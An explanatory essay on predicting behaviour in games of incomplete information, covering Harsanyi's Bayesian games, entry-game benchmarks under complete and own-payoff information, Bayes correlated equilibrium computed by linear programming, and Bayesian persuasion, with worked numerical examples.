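# Predicting behaviour in games when you do not know what the players know

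## What a prediction in a game depends on

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people or organisations each make a choice, and the result for each depends on the choices of all. Economists use it to predict how firms set prices, how bidders behave in an auction, and whether a supermarket chain opens a store in a town where a rival might open one too. To make such a prediction, they need to specify who the players are, what actions each can take, and what each gains or loses from every combination of actions. They also need to specify what the players know. A firm with a good market forecast acts differently from a firm without one, and may act differently again if it suspects that its rival has read the same forecast. An outside analyst can often find out a good deal about the gains and losses, but it is much harder to find out what the players knew. The question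 is how much the analyst can still predict without that information.

### Harsanyi's lottery

Until the 1960s game theorists worked almost entirely on games whose rules every player knows in full. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called this a major deficiency because the parties to real economic, political and military conflicts often lack this knowledge. The obstacle to modelling such conflicts was an infinite regress of beliefs. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, on what it believes firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, and so on without end. Each step after the first is a probability distribution over the distributions of the step before, and Harsanyi thought any model that included the whole sequence would be "extremely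 complicated and cumbersome".

Harsanyi dealt with the regress by imagining a lottery that nature runs before play begins. In the price example, two draws set each firm's costs and finances, and two more set how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees its own two draws but not its rival's, and both know the odds of the whole lottery. The regress remains, but nobody has to write it out, because firm 1 can use the odds and its own draws to work out what firm 2 probably believes, what firm 2 probably believes about firm 1, and as many further steps as it likes. Harsanyi called everything a player privately knows after the lottery the player's type. Games of this form are now called Bayesian games.

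Besides costs, players may not know which actions other players can take. For example, an army may not know how many guns the enemy has, and so may not know which attacks the enemy can mount. Harsanyi treated this as ignorance about payoffs, by modelling an impossible action as a possible one with a payoff so low that nobody would choose it. The models below therefore need only one kind of unknown fact, the state, which affects the players' payoffs.

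The odds of the lottery are the common prior. If players share a common prior, two firms that have read exactly the same reports, and both know it, must hold the same beliefs about demand. They can disagree only if they have different information. Harsanyi admitted that in some games no single lottery could have produced the players' beliefs. He showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968) that where a common prior exists it is essentially unique, so anyone who could list all the players' beliefs could work out the prior from them.

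### The base game and the information structure

Harsanyi's four draws do two different jobs. The cost draws determine what is at stake, and the information draws determine who finds out what. Later theorists pulled the two apart. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, divide every game of incomplete information into a base game (their term is "basic game") and an information structure. In symbols close to those of their survey, Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, the parts are these:

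- The base game G contains the players i = 1, …, I, the actions aᵢ open to each, the possible states θ, the payoff uᵢ(a, θ) that player i receives when the players choose the combination of actions a in state θ, and the prior ψ(θ), which is the probability of each state before anyone learns anything.
- The information structure S contains the signals tᵢ that each player might receive and a rule π(t | θ), which gives the probability of each combination of signals t in each state.

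A signal can be a message that somebody sends, but it can also be a market survey, a rumour, or an engineer's estimate of what a new plant will cost.

Suppose a firm does not know whether demand is good or bad and commissions a survey that is right four times in five. Bergemann and Morris use a table of this form in their survey article, with a general accuracy q instead of 0.8.

| Signal | Probability if demand is bad | Probability if demand is good |
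|---|---|---|
| b ("bad") | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| g ("good") | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each column adds up to one. The table alone does not tell the firm how likely good demand is after a favourable survey; for that it needs the prior as well. Let the prior probability of good demand be 0.3. Bayes' rule divides the probability of "good demand and signal g" by the total probability of signal g:

P(good | g) = ψ(good) π(g | good) / [ψ(good) π(g | good) + ψ(bad) π(g | bad)]

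= (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

After signal b, the same calculation gives 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10. A favourable survey roughly doubles the firm's confidence that demand is good, but leaves it well below 0.8 because good demand was unlikely to begin with. If the odds had been even at the start, a favourable survey would have raised the firm's confidence to exactly 0.8.

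If a second firm has a survey of the same accuracy, the table still describes each firm's signal correctly, but it no longer describes the information structure, which has to give the probability of each pair of signals. If both firms bought the same report, a firm that reads g is certain that its rival also read g. If they ran separate surveys with independent errors, a firm that reads g puts the chance that its rival also read g at only 0.22 / 0.38, or about 0.58. Its belief about demand is 0.63 either way. If the firm would do well alone in the market but badly with a rival in it, its certainty about the rival's signal may well determine whether it enters.

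### Strategies, equilibrium and outcomes

A strategy is a player's complete plan: for every signal the player might receive, it gives the action to take, or the probability of taking each action. Write βᵢ(aᵢ | tᵢ) for the probability that player i takes action aᵢ after signal tᵢ. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Bayes Nash equilibrium if no player, after any signal, could expect to do better by switching to another action while the others keep to their strategies. Formally, for every player i, every signal tᵢ, every action aᵢ that the player sometimes takes after that signal, and every alternative aᵢ′,

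Σ ψ(θ) π(t | θ) β₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) ≥ Σ ψ(θ) π(t | θ) β₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ).

The subscript −i means "everyone except i", and β₋ᵢ is the product of the others' probabilities. Both sums run over everything player i does not see: the state and the others' signals and actions. The first two factors form the numerator of Bayes' rule. The denominator does not appear because it is the same positive number on both sides and cancels.

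The formula relies on strong assumptions that the players know the base game, the information structure and one another's strategies, and that they calculate without error. They also never consider that an opponent might choose irrationally, a convention that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) attributes to Harsanyi and later students of Bayesian games. They are uncertain only about the state and the others' signals.

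An equilibrium produces an outcome, the joint probability distribution of actions and states:

μ(a, θ) = ψ(θ) Σ π(t | θ) β₁(a₁ | t₁) × … × β_I(a_I | t_I),

where the sum runs over all combinations of signals. This is the object an analyst wants to predict. It gives, for example, the probability that demand is bad and both firms enter anyway. The signals appear on the right-hand side and have dropped out on the left, so two quite different information structures can leave the same outcome behind.

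### Knowing what others know

The comparison between one shared report and two separate surveys involved a belief about another player's belief, which economists call a higher-order belief. Such beliefs can change behaviour even when nobody doubts the underlying fact. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives for a class knowing that the instructor will be late, and each thinks that she alone knows it. Then one of them mentions it aloud. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, that they know that she knows, and so on.

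Suppose two of the students would enjoy going out for coffee together, but each would rather stay in her seat than go alone. Before the remark, each expects the other to wait for a punctual instructor, so each stays. After the remark, leaving together is an equilibrium, although the payoffs are unchanged and each student already knew the fact. Philosophers and game theorists say that the fact was mutual knowledge before the remark, because everybody knew it, and that the remark made it common knowledge.

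An information structure can already express the difference. Suppose one student always learns whether the instructor will be late, while the other learns it one time in ten and otherwise hears nothing. When the second student does learn it, both know the fact, but the first still assigns only a one-in-ten probability to the other's knowing. The first student's signal determines her belief about the instructor and, through the rule π, her belief about her classmate. Harsanyi's types do this in general.

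### Complete, own-payoff and no information

Three information structures serve as reference points. Under complete information, every player learns the state, and this is common knowledge. Two students who both know about the late instructor do not have complete information if each thinks she is the only one who knows. Under no information, the players know the rules, the prior and the payoffs in each state, but learn nothing more about which state they are in, and they know that the same is true of everyone else. Under own-payoff information, each player knows her own payoffs but only the distribution of the other players' payoffs.

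*Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2022) compares these cases for two firms deciding whether to operate in a market. The state is a pair of payoff shocks, one for each firm, representing whatever makes the market more or less profitable for that firm than an outsider would guess.

| Information structure | What firm 1 observes | What firm 2 observes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Both shocks | Both shocks |
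| Own-payoff | Its own shock | Its own shock |
| One-sided | Its own shock | Nothing |
| None | Nothing | Nothing |

From each row of the table to the next, at least one firm loses information and none gains any. Players need not be equally well informed, as in the one-sided case. Koh finds this case a credible description of some real rivalries, such as one between a large chain that has researched the site and a smaller chain that may not have.

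Papers use different names for the cases in the table. Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, use "minimal information" for the own-payoff case and call its signals uninformative because they reveal nothing about the rival. Yet each of their firms knows its own profit conditions exactly, which is far more than Koh's firms know in the bottom row. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025) calls the own-payoff case "perfectly private information or incomplete information". A reader who meets the phrase "no information" therefore has to check what it covers, since it could mean no information about the rival's costs or none about anyone's costs, including the firm's own.

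The answer also depends on what the state is. If the only unknown is the level of demand, and demand enters both firms' profits in a known way, a firm that knows its own payoffs can work out the level of demand and so its rival's payoffs. Own-payoff information then amounts to complete information. If the unknowns are two separate cost levels, own-payoff information falls far short of complete information. Mixed cases are also common. *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (Bergemann and Morris, 2011) gives the example of oligopolists who surely know their own costs, while an analyst has no idea what they believe about demand. Such firms know part of what determines their profits and may be guessing at the rest, so they may not fit any of the three labels.

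### What the analyst cannot see

An analyst can find evidence about the base game. The rules of an auction fix who pays what, a planning office knows which sites a retailer may build on, and an accountant can make a fair estimate of a store's rent and wages. Even where the records are poor, the analyst can usually argue for a range of payoffs, and others can check the argument. There is seldom comparable evidence about signals. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, point out that the information structure is in the agents' minds and need not have any observable counterpart. A memo in a company's files may show what the company thought about demand, but it will rarely show what the company thought its rival thought.

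Players' signals make a large difference to the prediction. In an entry game that Magnolfi and Roncoroni work through, both firms enter with probability 1/16 under complete information and 4/25 under own-payoff information, although payoffs and prior are identical. An analyst who knew the payoffs exactly but guessed the wrong information structure would still be off by a factor of more than two.

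Payoffs, like signals, sometimes cannot be observed directly. Econometricians often infer firms' profits from their decisions to enter a market or stay out, and that inference depends on an assumption about what the firms knew. They have usually assumed one of two convenient cases, complete information or own-payoff information. Grieco (2014), in *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures*, relaxed this assumption for data on grocery store openings and closings, and found that the more restrictive versions can give qualitatively misleading predictions about conditions nobody has yet observed.

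Bergemann and Morris propose holding the base game fixed and asking which outcomes could occur under at least one information structure. They call these outcomes Bayes correlated equilibria. They acknowledge that although this approach allows every pattern of signals, it still requires the players to share a common prior.

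## Computing the two benchmark predictions

An analyst with no evidence about the players' signals can start by solving the game twice, first assuming that the players know a great deal and then assuming that they know little. If the two predictions are far apart, the missing evidence matters. It may still matter when they are close, because players with an intermediate amount of information can behave in ways that fall outside the range between the two predictions.

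### One firm and an uncertain investment

Bergemann and Morris introduce the method in their survey with the example of a single firm deciding whether to invest. The good and bad states are equally likely. Investing loses 1 in the bad state and earns x in the good one, and staying out earns nothing. They draw their graphs for x = 0.55.

With no information, the firm can only weigh the two states by their prior probabilities:

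½ × (−1) + ½ × 0.55 = −0.225.

The firm expects a loss, so it never invests. With complete information, it invests exactly when the state is good, which is half the time, and earns 0.275 on average. The two predictions therefore differ only in the good state.

With partial information, the firm invests if the probability p it assigns to the good state satisfies 0.55p − (1 − p) ≥ 0, that is, if p is at least 1/1.55, or about 0.645. If the firm commissions a survey that is right six times in ten, a favourable result raises p only from 0.5 to 0.6, so the firm behaves as it would with no survey. If the survey is right eight times in ten, the firm invests after every favourable result. Favourable results come half the time, so the firm invests as often as it would under complete information, but one in five of those investments now falls in the bad state. An analyst who recorded only how often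 the firm invested could not tell whether it had this survey or complete information. Some other signals would make the firm invest more often than it does with either no information or complete information.

Oyama (2023), in *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, solves a version with two firms, each of which gains an extra amount ε if both invest (or loses it, if ε is negative). He restricts ε to values between −x and (1 − x)/2, or −0.55 and 0.225 when x = 0.55. Within those limits, the rival's choice never changes a firm's best action under either no information or complete information. With no information neither firm invests, and with complete information both invest in the good state and neither in the bad. With a larger bonus, say 0.3, the rival's choice would matter. Two firms that both invested with no information would each expect −0.225 + 0.3 = 0.075, so both investing would be an equilibrium,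 and so would both staying out. When the rival's choice can change a firm's best action, the analyst has to work out what each firm expects the other to do.

### Two firms deciding whether to enter a market

The entry game of Magnolfi and Roncoroni is a small example of this kind. Firm i earns eᵢ if it enters alone, eᵢ − ½ if its rival enters too, and nothing if it stays out. Nature draws e₁ and e₂ independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The state is the pair (e₁, e₂).

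Under complete information both firms see both numbers. A firm with eᵢ below 0 stays out whatever its rival does, and this happens with probability 1/2. A firm with eᵢ above ½ makes a profit even against a rival, so it always enters; this has probability 1/4. In the remaining quarter of cases, with eᵢ between 0 and ½, the firm wants to enter only if the other stays out. Crossing the two firms' cases gives nine combinations:

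| | e₂ below 0 | e₂ from 0 to ½ | e₂ above ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ below 0 | nobody enters (1/4) | firm 2 enters (1/8) | firm 2 enters (1/8) |
| e₁ from 0 to ½ | firm 1 enters (1/8) | one of them enters (1/16) | firm 2 enters (1/16) |
| e₁ above ½ | firm 1 enters (1/8) | firm 1 enters (1/16) | both enter (1/16) |

Adding up the cells, the market has no entrant with probability 1/4, one with probability 11/16 and two with probability 1/16.

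The middle cell has more than one equilibrium because either firm could be the one that enters, and the payoffs don't determine which. The probability that firm 2 is alone in the market therefore ranges from 5/16 to 3/8, depending on how the firms select an equilibrium. The number of entrants is the same either way. *Multiplicity of Equilibria and Information Structures in Empirical Games* (Borkovsky, Ellickson and colleagues, 2014) credits Bresnahan and Reiss with the practice of predicting how many firms serve a market without predicting which ones.

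Even the number of entrants is uniquely predicted only if the firms do not randomise. The middle cell has a third equilibrium, in which firm 1 enters with probability 2e₂ and firm 2 with probability 2e₁, so each is indifferent between entering and staying out. Averaged over the cell, each firm enters half the time, so both enter in a quarter of these cases and neither does in another quarter. This raises the probability of two entrants from 1/16 to 1/16 + 1/64 = 5/64. Magnolfi and Roncoroni print 1/16 for this equilibrium too, which would be right if the firms tossed a single coin to decide which of them enters. Most applied work ignores randomising, as Grieco notes in *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures*, but *An Adversarial Approach for Models with a Linear-in-Measures Representation* (2026) keeps all three equilibria in its version of the game.

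Under own-payoff information firm 1 sees e₁ but not e₂. Since the draws are independent, e₁ tells it nothing about its rival, and it assigns the same probability p to the rival's entry whatever its own draw. Its expected payoff from entering is e₁ − p/2, so it enters when e₁ is at least p/2. Firm 2 reasons in the same way. Each firm therefore has a threshold, t₁ or t₂, above which it enters. The chance that a number drawn evenly from −1 to 1 exceeds t is (1 − t)/2, so the thresholds must satisfy

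t₁ = (1 − t₂)/4 and t₂ = (1 − t₁)/4.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives t₁ − t₂ = (t₁ − t₂)/4, so the thresholds are equal. The common threshold t then satisfies 4t = 1 − t, so the game's only equilibrium has t = 1/5. Each firm enters with probability 2/5. The market has two entrants with probability (2/5)² = 4/25, none with probability (3/5)² = 9/25, and one with probability 12/25.

Magnolfi and Roncoroni also consider the case in which firm 1 sees both payoffs and firm 2 sees only its own. The firms move at the same time, but firm 1 knows e₂ and firm 2's strategy, so it can work out whether firm 2 will enter. If firm 1 expects firm 2 to enter, it enters only if e₁ exceeds 1/2, which happens with probability 1/4. Firm 2's expected payoff from entering is then e₂ − 1/8. If firm 1 expects firm 2 to stay out, it enters whenever e₁ is positive, which happens with probability 1/2,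 so entering anyway would give firm 2 an expected payoff of only e₂ − 1/4.

When e₂ is between 1/8 and 1/4, firm 2 does whatever firm 1 expects it to do. Suppose e₂ = 0.2. If firm 1 expects firm 2 to enter, firm 2 can expect to earn 0.075 by entering, so it enters. If firm 1 expects firm 2 to stay out, firm 2 would lose 0.05 on average by entering, so it stays out. Any threshold from 1/8 to 1/4 is therefore an equilibrium. With a threshold of 1/8, firm 2 enters with probability 7/16 and firm 1 also enters in a quarter of those cases, so both enter with probability 7/64. With a threshold of 1/4, both enter with probability 6/64.

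At the lower threshold, firm 2 benefits from not knowing e₁. It enters 28 of the 64 markets and earns about 0.19 on average, while firm 1 enters 25 and earns about 0.17. Firm 1 knows that firm 2 cannot react to e₁, so it stays out more often.

| Who sees what | No entrant | One entrant | Two entrants | Average number of entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms see both payoffs (no randomising) | 1/4 | 11/16 | 1/16 | 0.81 |
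| Firm 1 sees both, firm 2 its own (threshold 1/8) | 9/32 | 39/64 | 7/64 | 0.83 |
| Each firm sees its own payoff | 9/25 | 12/25 | 4/25 | 0.80 |

The average number of entrants hardly changes from row to row of the table, so an analyst who wants only the expected number of shops in a whole region could use any row. The choice matters a great deal to a competition authority, which cares how many towns have two shops and how many have none.

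### Where the extra duopolies come from

If 400 markets matched the probabilities exactly, under complete information 100 would have no entrant, 275 one and 25 two. Under own-payoff information, 144 would have no entrant, 192 one and 64 two.

The 25 duopolies under complete information are the markets where both draws exceed ½. These firms enter whatever they believe about each other, so the same 25 markets also have two entrants under own-payoff information. In each of the 39 additional duopolies, at least one firm has a draw between 1/5 and ½. Any such firm loses money and would have stayed out had it known its rival would enter, but it was right to enter given what it knew, because the rival had a 3/5 chance of staying out. Magnolfi and Roncoroni give this as the general reason why complete information produces the fewest duopolies of any information structure in which firms know their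 own payoffs. It is also why a wrong assumption about information leads to a wrong estimate of how much competition reduces profits.

Uncertainty also keeps firms out of markets. Of the 144 empty markets, 100 would have been unprofitable for any firm. In the other 44, at least one firm would have made a profit alone, but every such firm had a draw below 1/5 and stayed out because a rival might enter. Grieco points out that a complete-information model in which firms do not randomise cannot produce markets like these. An analyst who uses such a model will conclude that every empty market is unprofitable even for a monopolist, and will be wrong about these 44.

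Less information does not always mean more duopolies. If the firms did not see even their own draws, each would expect exactly zero from a monopoly and a loss from entering if its rival might enter too, so in equilibrium they would never both enter. Among the cases worked out here, duopolies are most common when firms see their own draws but not each other's, because a firm with a good draw may then enter without knowing that its rival has one too.

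### Why modellers use each benchmark

One argument for assuming complete information is that competitors in a small market can see much of what determines one another's profits. In the rural grocery markets that Grieco studies, everyone in the trade can observe the terrain, the zoning rules, local tastes, the available sites, and the quality of a rival's goods and service. Complete information also suits a market that has settled down. As long as no firm randomises, none in the complete-information equilibrium would want to reverse its decision after seeing what its rival did. Under own-payoff information, the losers in those 39 duopolies would want to leave as soon as both shops had opened. If an analyst's data record shops that have traded side by side for years, it is hard to defend a prediction in which so many shops regret opening.

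Own-payoff information is also plausible in some cases. Grieco lists things a grocer can keep private: its supplier contracts, its managers' skill, its other uses for its money, and how easily it could join a distribution network. Firms sometimes build shops they regret, and a model in which they always foresee their rivals' moves leaves this out. The assumption seems most plausible when firms must commit before they can observe one another.

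The stage of competition can therefore matter as much as the industry. *Identification and Estimation of Demand Models* (2023) uses both kinds of assumption in one model. When firms set prices, they have complete information, which is the standard assumption for that stage. When they choose which products to offer, they are still unsure about demand, and each firm has a signal shared by all firms and a private one. Earlier models that the paper cites assumed complete information at both stages.

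These arguments are reasonable, but they do not seem to explain why the two benchmarks became popular. *Empirical Games of Market Entry and Spatial Competition in Retail Industries* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2015) finds that researchers use both to model the same sort of decision, whether and where to open a shop. Borkovsky and colleagues explain that researchers have typically needed strong assumptions about information to keep their models tractable. They think that in many markets a firm's payoff probably has a public part and a private part, which fits neither benchmark.

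Under complete information, the analyst does not need to model firms' beliefs. For each draw of payoffs, the analyst checks every combination of entry decisions to see whether any firm would want to change its own. This is easy with two firms, but ten potential entrants have 1,024 combinations. Under own-payoff information with independent draws, a firm needs to know only how likely each rival is to enter. With ten firms, the analyst then solves ten equations in ten probabilities, or just one equation if the firms are identical and behave alike.

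The saving grows when firms also choose locations. Seim's *An Empirical Model of Firm Entry with Endogenous Product-Type Choices* treats the location choices of video retailers as a game of incomplete information, and estimates it with an algorithm that solves for the equilibrium again at every trial value of the parameters. Grieco describes a further shortcut for such models. If firms that look alike to the analyst also look alike to one another, the analyst can use the share of them that enters in the data as the probability of entry that their rivals expected. The shortcut fails if the firms can see anything about one another that the analyst cannot.

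An assumption made for convenience can also remove from a model the behaviour an analyst wants to explain. Borkovsky and colleagues give an example from models of firms that compete over many periods, which have usually assumed that every firm observes its rivals' capacity, product quality and know-how. Economic theorists explain limit pricing, in which an established firm charges a low price to discourage a newcomer, by supposing that the newcomer does not know how efficient the established firm is. A model in which every firm observes its rivals' costs rules out this explanation, because a low price would give the newcomer no new information.

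Both benchmarks for the entry game also assume that a firm knows its own profits before it enters. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* drops that assumption and lets firms pay for more precise signals about their own payoffs. Applied to American airlines' decisions about which routes to enter, the model implies that low-cost carriers buy less precise information than other airlines. If so, two airlines considering the same route may differ in how precisely they know their own profits, and a single benchmark applied to both would be wrong about at least one.

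## Computing every prediction that some information could produce

Complete information and own-payoff information are two of infinitely many information structures, so an analyst cannot solve a game separately under each one. Bergemann and Morris proved that the outcomes that can arise under at least one information structure, called Bayes correlated equilibria (BCE), are exactly those that satisfy a short list of linear conditions. An analyst can check these conditions without describing any signals, and can search all the BCE at once with a standard computer routine.

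### The prior and obedience

To be a BCE, an outcome μ(a, θ) must match the prior. For every state θ,

Σ μ(a, θ) = ψ(θ),

where the sum runs over all combinations of actions. If demand is good half the time, the probabilities of everything the firms might do when demand is good must add up to one half. Firms may learn a lot about demand or very little, but learning about it does not change it.

The outcome must also satisfy obedience. Imagine a mediator who knows the state, picks a combination of actions with the probabilities in μ, and privately tells each player which action to take and nothing else. Obedience holds if every player is willing to follow the recommendation, provided that the others follow theirs. For every player i, every action aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′,

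Σ μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) ≥ Σ μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ).

Both sums run over the states and the other players' actions. The left side gives player i's payoff from taking aᵢ when the mediator recommends it, and the right side gives the payoff from taking aᵢ′ instead. The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels, as in the definition of Bayes Nash equilibrium.

A recommendation carries information even though it names only an action. If the mediator is more likely to recommend investing when demand is good, a firm that is told to invest should raise its estimate of the chance that demand is good. It may also have reason to expect that its rival received the same recommendation.

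No such mediator has to exist. The recommendation stands in for whatever a player might have learned that would lead to that action, such as a survey, a rumour, or a conversation with a supplier. Bergemann and Morris point out in their survey that when there is only one possible state, a BCE is the same as a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974. The mediator can then only coordinate the players, but with several states it can also base its recommendations on facts that the players could not work out even by pooling everything they know.

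### Why the conditions capture every information structure

Oyama writes out both directions of the proof in his lecture notes. One direction starts with any information structure and any Bayes Nash equilibrium, with outcome μ. In each state θ, the probabilities of all signals add up to one, and so do the probabilities of all actions after each signal. Summing μ over actions therefore leaves ψ(θ), so μ matches the prior.

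For obedience, take a signal tᵢ after which player i sometimes chooses aᵢ. Since the players are in equilibrium,

Σ ψ(θ) π(t | θ) β₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0.

There is one such inequality for each of these signals. Multiply each by βᵢ(aᵢ | tᵢ), the probability that the player takes aᵢ after that signal, and add them all up. Signals after which the player never takes aᵢ would contribute zero, so it does no harm to include them. The product of ψ, π and all the players' β's, summed over the signals, is by definition μ(a, θ). The result is therefore

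Σ μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

which is the obedience condition.

Suppose investing is a firm's best choice after a favourable survey, and also after hearing that a big customer plans to expand. Then, as the algebra shows, investing is still the best choice if the firm forgets which of the two happened and remembers only that it decided to invest.

For the other direction, start with any μ that matches the prior and satisfies obedience. Build an information structure in which each player's signals are the names of that player's actions, and let

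π(a | θ) = μ(a, θ) / ψ(θ).

In each state these probabilities add up to one, because μ matches the prior. If every player takes the action specified by their signal, their behaviour produces μ. This behaviour is an equilibrium because, with these signals and strategies, the equilibrium condition becomes the obedience condition, which holds by assumption.

Economists call this kind of argument a revelation principle. It greatly reduces the number of signals an analyst has to consider. Firms may read hundreds of reports, but if each firm only decides whether to invest, two signals per firm are enough to reproduce any outcome those reports could cause.

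### Finding the highest and lowest values

Suppose an analyst wants to know the average number of firms that invest, or the probability that both do. Any such quantity has the form Σ w(a, θ) μ(a, θ), where w(a, θ) is the value of the quantity when the players choose a in state θ. For the average number of investors, w simply counts the firms that invest in a. The highest possible value is the solution to this problem:

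maximise Σ w(a, θ) μ(a, θ)

subject to the prior condition, the obedience conditions, and μ(a, θ) ≥ 0 for all a and θ.

The unknowns, the probabilities μ(a, θ), enter the objective and every constraint linearly, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. Minimising instead of maximising gives the lowest possible value. Every value in between is also possible, because a weighted average of two BCE satisfies the same linear conditions and so is also a BCE.

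With two firms, two actions each and two states, there are eight unknowns, two equations for the prior and four obedience inequalities. The program grows quickly with the number of players. In the games that *Game, Set, Quantum* (2026) considers, each of n players has two possible types and two actions, so there are 2²ⁿ unknowns, which is 16 for two players and more than a million for ten. An analyst can often make the program smaller by treating identical firms alike. If an outcome maximises the total number of investors, so does that outcome with the firms' names swapped, and so does the average of the two.

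### Investment above both benchmarks

Take again the single firm that loses 1 by investing in the bad state and earns 0.55 in the good state, with each state equally likely. Let p_B and p_G be the probabilities that it invests in the bad and the good state. A firm that hears "invest" is willing to do so if

½ × (−1) × p_B + ½ × 0.55 × p_G ≥ 0, or p_B ≤ 0.55 p_G.

The firm must also be willing to stay out when it hears "stay out", but this adds no further restriction. Investing every time would lose 0.225 on average, so if the firm does not lose on average by investing when it hears "invest", it would lose on average by investing when it hears "stay out".

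The average amount of investment is ½p_B + ½p_G. By obedience this is at most ½ × 0.55p_G + ½p_G = 0.775p_G, which is at most 0.775. The firm reaches this limit if it always invests in the good state and invests 55% of the time in the bad one:

| | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | 27.5% | 50% |
| Firm stays out | 22.5% | 0% |

Under the signal that does this, the firm always hears "invest" when the state is good and sometimes hears it when the state is bad. A firm that hears "invest" assigns the good state a probability of 0.5/0.775, or about 0.645, which is exactly where investing breaks even. A firm that hears "stay out" is certain that the state is bad. On average the firm earns nothing, so the signal is worth no more to it than no information, although it changes the firm's behaviour in more than three quarters of cases.

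Investment can therefore range from 0 to 77.5%, while the two benchmarks suggest 0 to 50%. This range is wide, but the firm cannot invest in more than 55% of bad states, whatever it knows. If an analyst found a large set of such firms investing in 60% of bad states, no assumption about what they had learned from surveys or rumours could explain it. The analyst would have to drop the assumed payoffs, the assumed prior or the assumption that the firms are rational.

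A lenient test could produce the maximum without anyone intending it. Suppose every good project passes a technical trial and 55% of bad projects also pass. A firm that invests after each pass then invests 77.5% of the time. However, the maximum is fragile. If 56% of bad projects pass, a pass no longer raises the firm's confidence enough for it to invest, and investment drops from 77.5% to zero. The firm's information could happen to fall close to this limit, but an analyst has no particular reason to expect that.

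### Bayesian persuasion

The same calculation appeared earlier in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which studies how to influence someone by choosing what they will learn. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants a just verdict. Both believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. Without an investigation she always acquits, but if an investigation established the truth, she would convict 30% of the time.

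The prosecutor can double this figure by choosing the right investigation. Suppose it points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It then points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the defendants it points to are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and knows why the prosecutor chose this investigation. As in the investment example, she is indifferent between her two options when she takes the action the prosecutor wants, and certain of the truth when she does not.

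Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the problem with a graph instead of a linear program. A signal can leave the judge with different beliefs, but these must average to her prior. Here she ends up with a belief of 0 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in 60%, which average to her prior because 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. They also show the converse, that any set of beliefs that averages to the prior can come from some signal, so the designer's problem is to choose how to split the prior.

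The firm invests with probability 0 when its belief p that the state is good is below 0.645, and with probability 1 otherwise. If information splits the prior into two beliefs, the average probability of investment lies on the straight line between the two corresponding points on the graph of this function. The highest attainable probability is therefore the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph. This curve rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.645 and then stays flat. At the prior of p = 0.5, its height is 0.5/0.645 = 0.775, which matches the linear program's answer.

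Economists call this method concavification. If the graph is concave, revealing nothing is best because no signal can raise the designer's payoff, and if it is convex, full disclosure is best. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) traces the technique to Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games.

The graph is easy to draw for two or three states but hard to use for many. Adding a second player makes it much harder to use, because each player's choice then depends on beliefs about the other's beliefs as well as about the state. Linear programming avoids this difficulty because its unknowns are actions and states, but it also has limits. Bergemann and Morris report that in their work on auctions with many bidders, linear programs suggested possible results, but the proofs used neither method.

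### Two firms, and who hears what

In the version with two such firms, each gains an extra ε if both invest. A positive ε might represent a shared supplier network that becomes cheaper to run, and a negative one competition for the same customers. Suppose a government wants as much total investment as possible. For small ε, its best outcome has both firms investing whenever the state is good. It remains to find how often they can invest in the bad state.

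Let p_B be the probability that a given firm invests in the bad state, and r_B the probability that both do. A firm that hears "invest" is willing to obey if

p_B ≤ 0.55 + ε + ε r_B.

When ε is positive, the right-hand side is largest if the firms invest together as often as possible. The government should therefore use a public signal, one that both firms see and know that both see. Then r_B = p_B, and solving for p_B gives

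p_B = (0.55 + ε) / (1 − ε).

For ε = 0.1 this is 0.65/0.9, or about 0.722. When ε is negative, the government wants the firms to invest together in the bad state as rarely as possible. For ε = −0.1 it can prevent this entirely. In 90% of bad states it picks one of the two firms with equal probability and privately tells only that firm to invest, so p_B = 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. In the other 10% it tells both to stay out.

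A firm that hears "invest" in this scheme does not know whether the state is good and its rival is investing too, or the state is bad and it is investing alone. If the signal were public, a firm that invested would lose 1.1 in the bad state instead of 1, so it would need a higher probability of the good state to be willing to invest.

The table compares the highest possible p_B under three ways of sending the signals in the bad state. In the middle column, the government decides separately for each firm.

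| | Both firms hear the same | Signals are independent | Firms hear "invest" together as rarely as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 0.722 | 0.699 | 0.688 |
| ε = −0.1 | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.450 |

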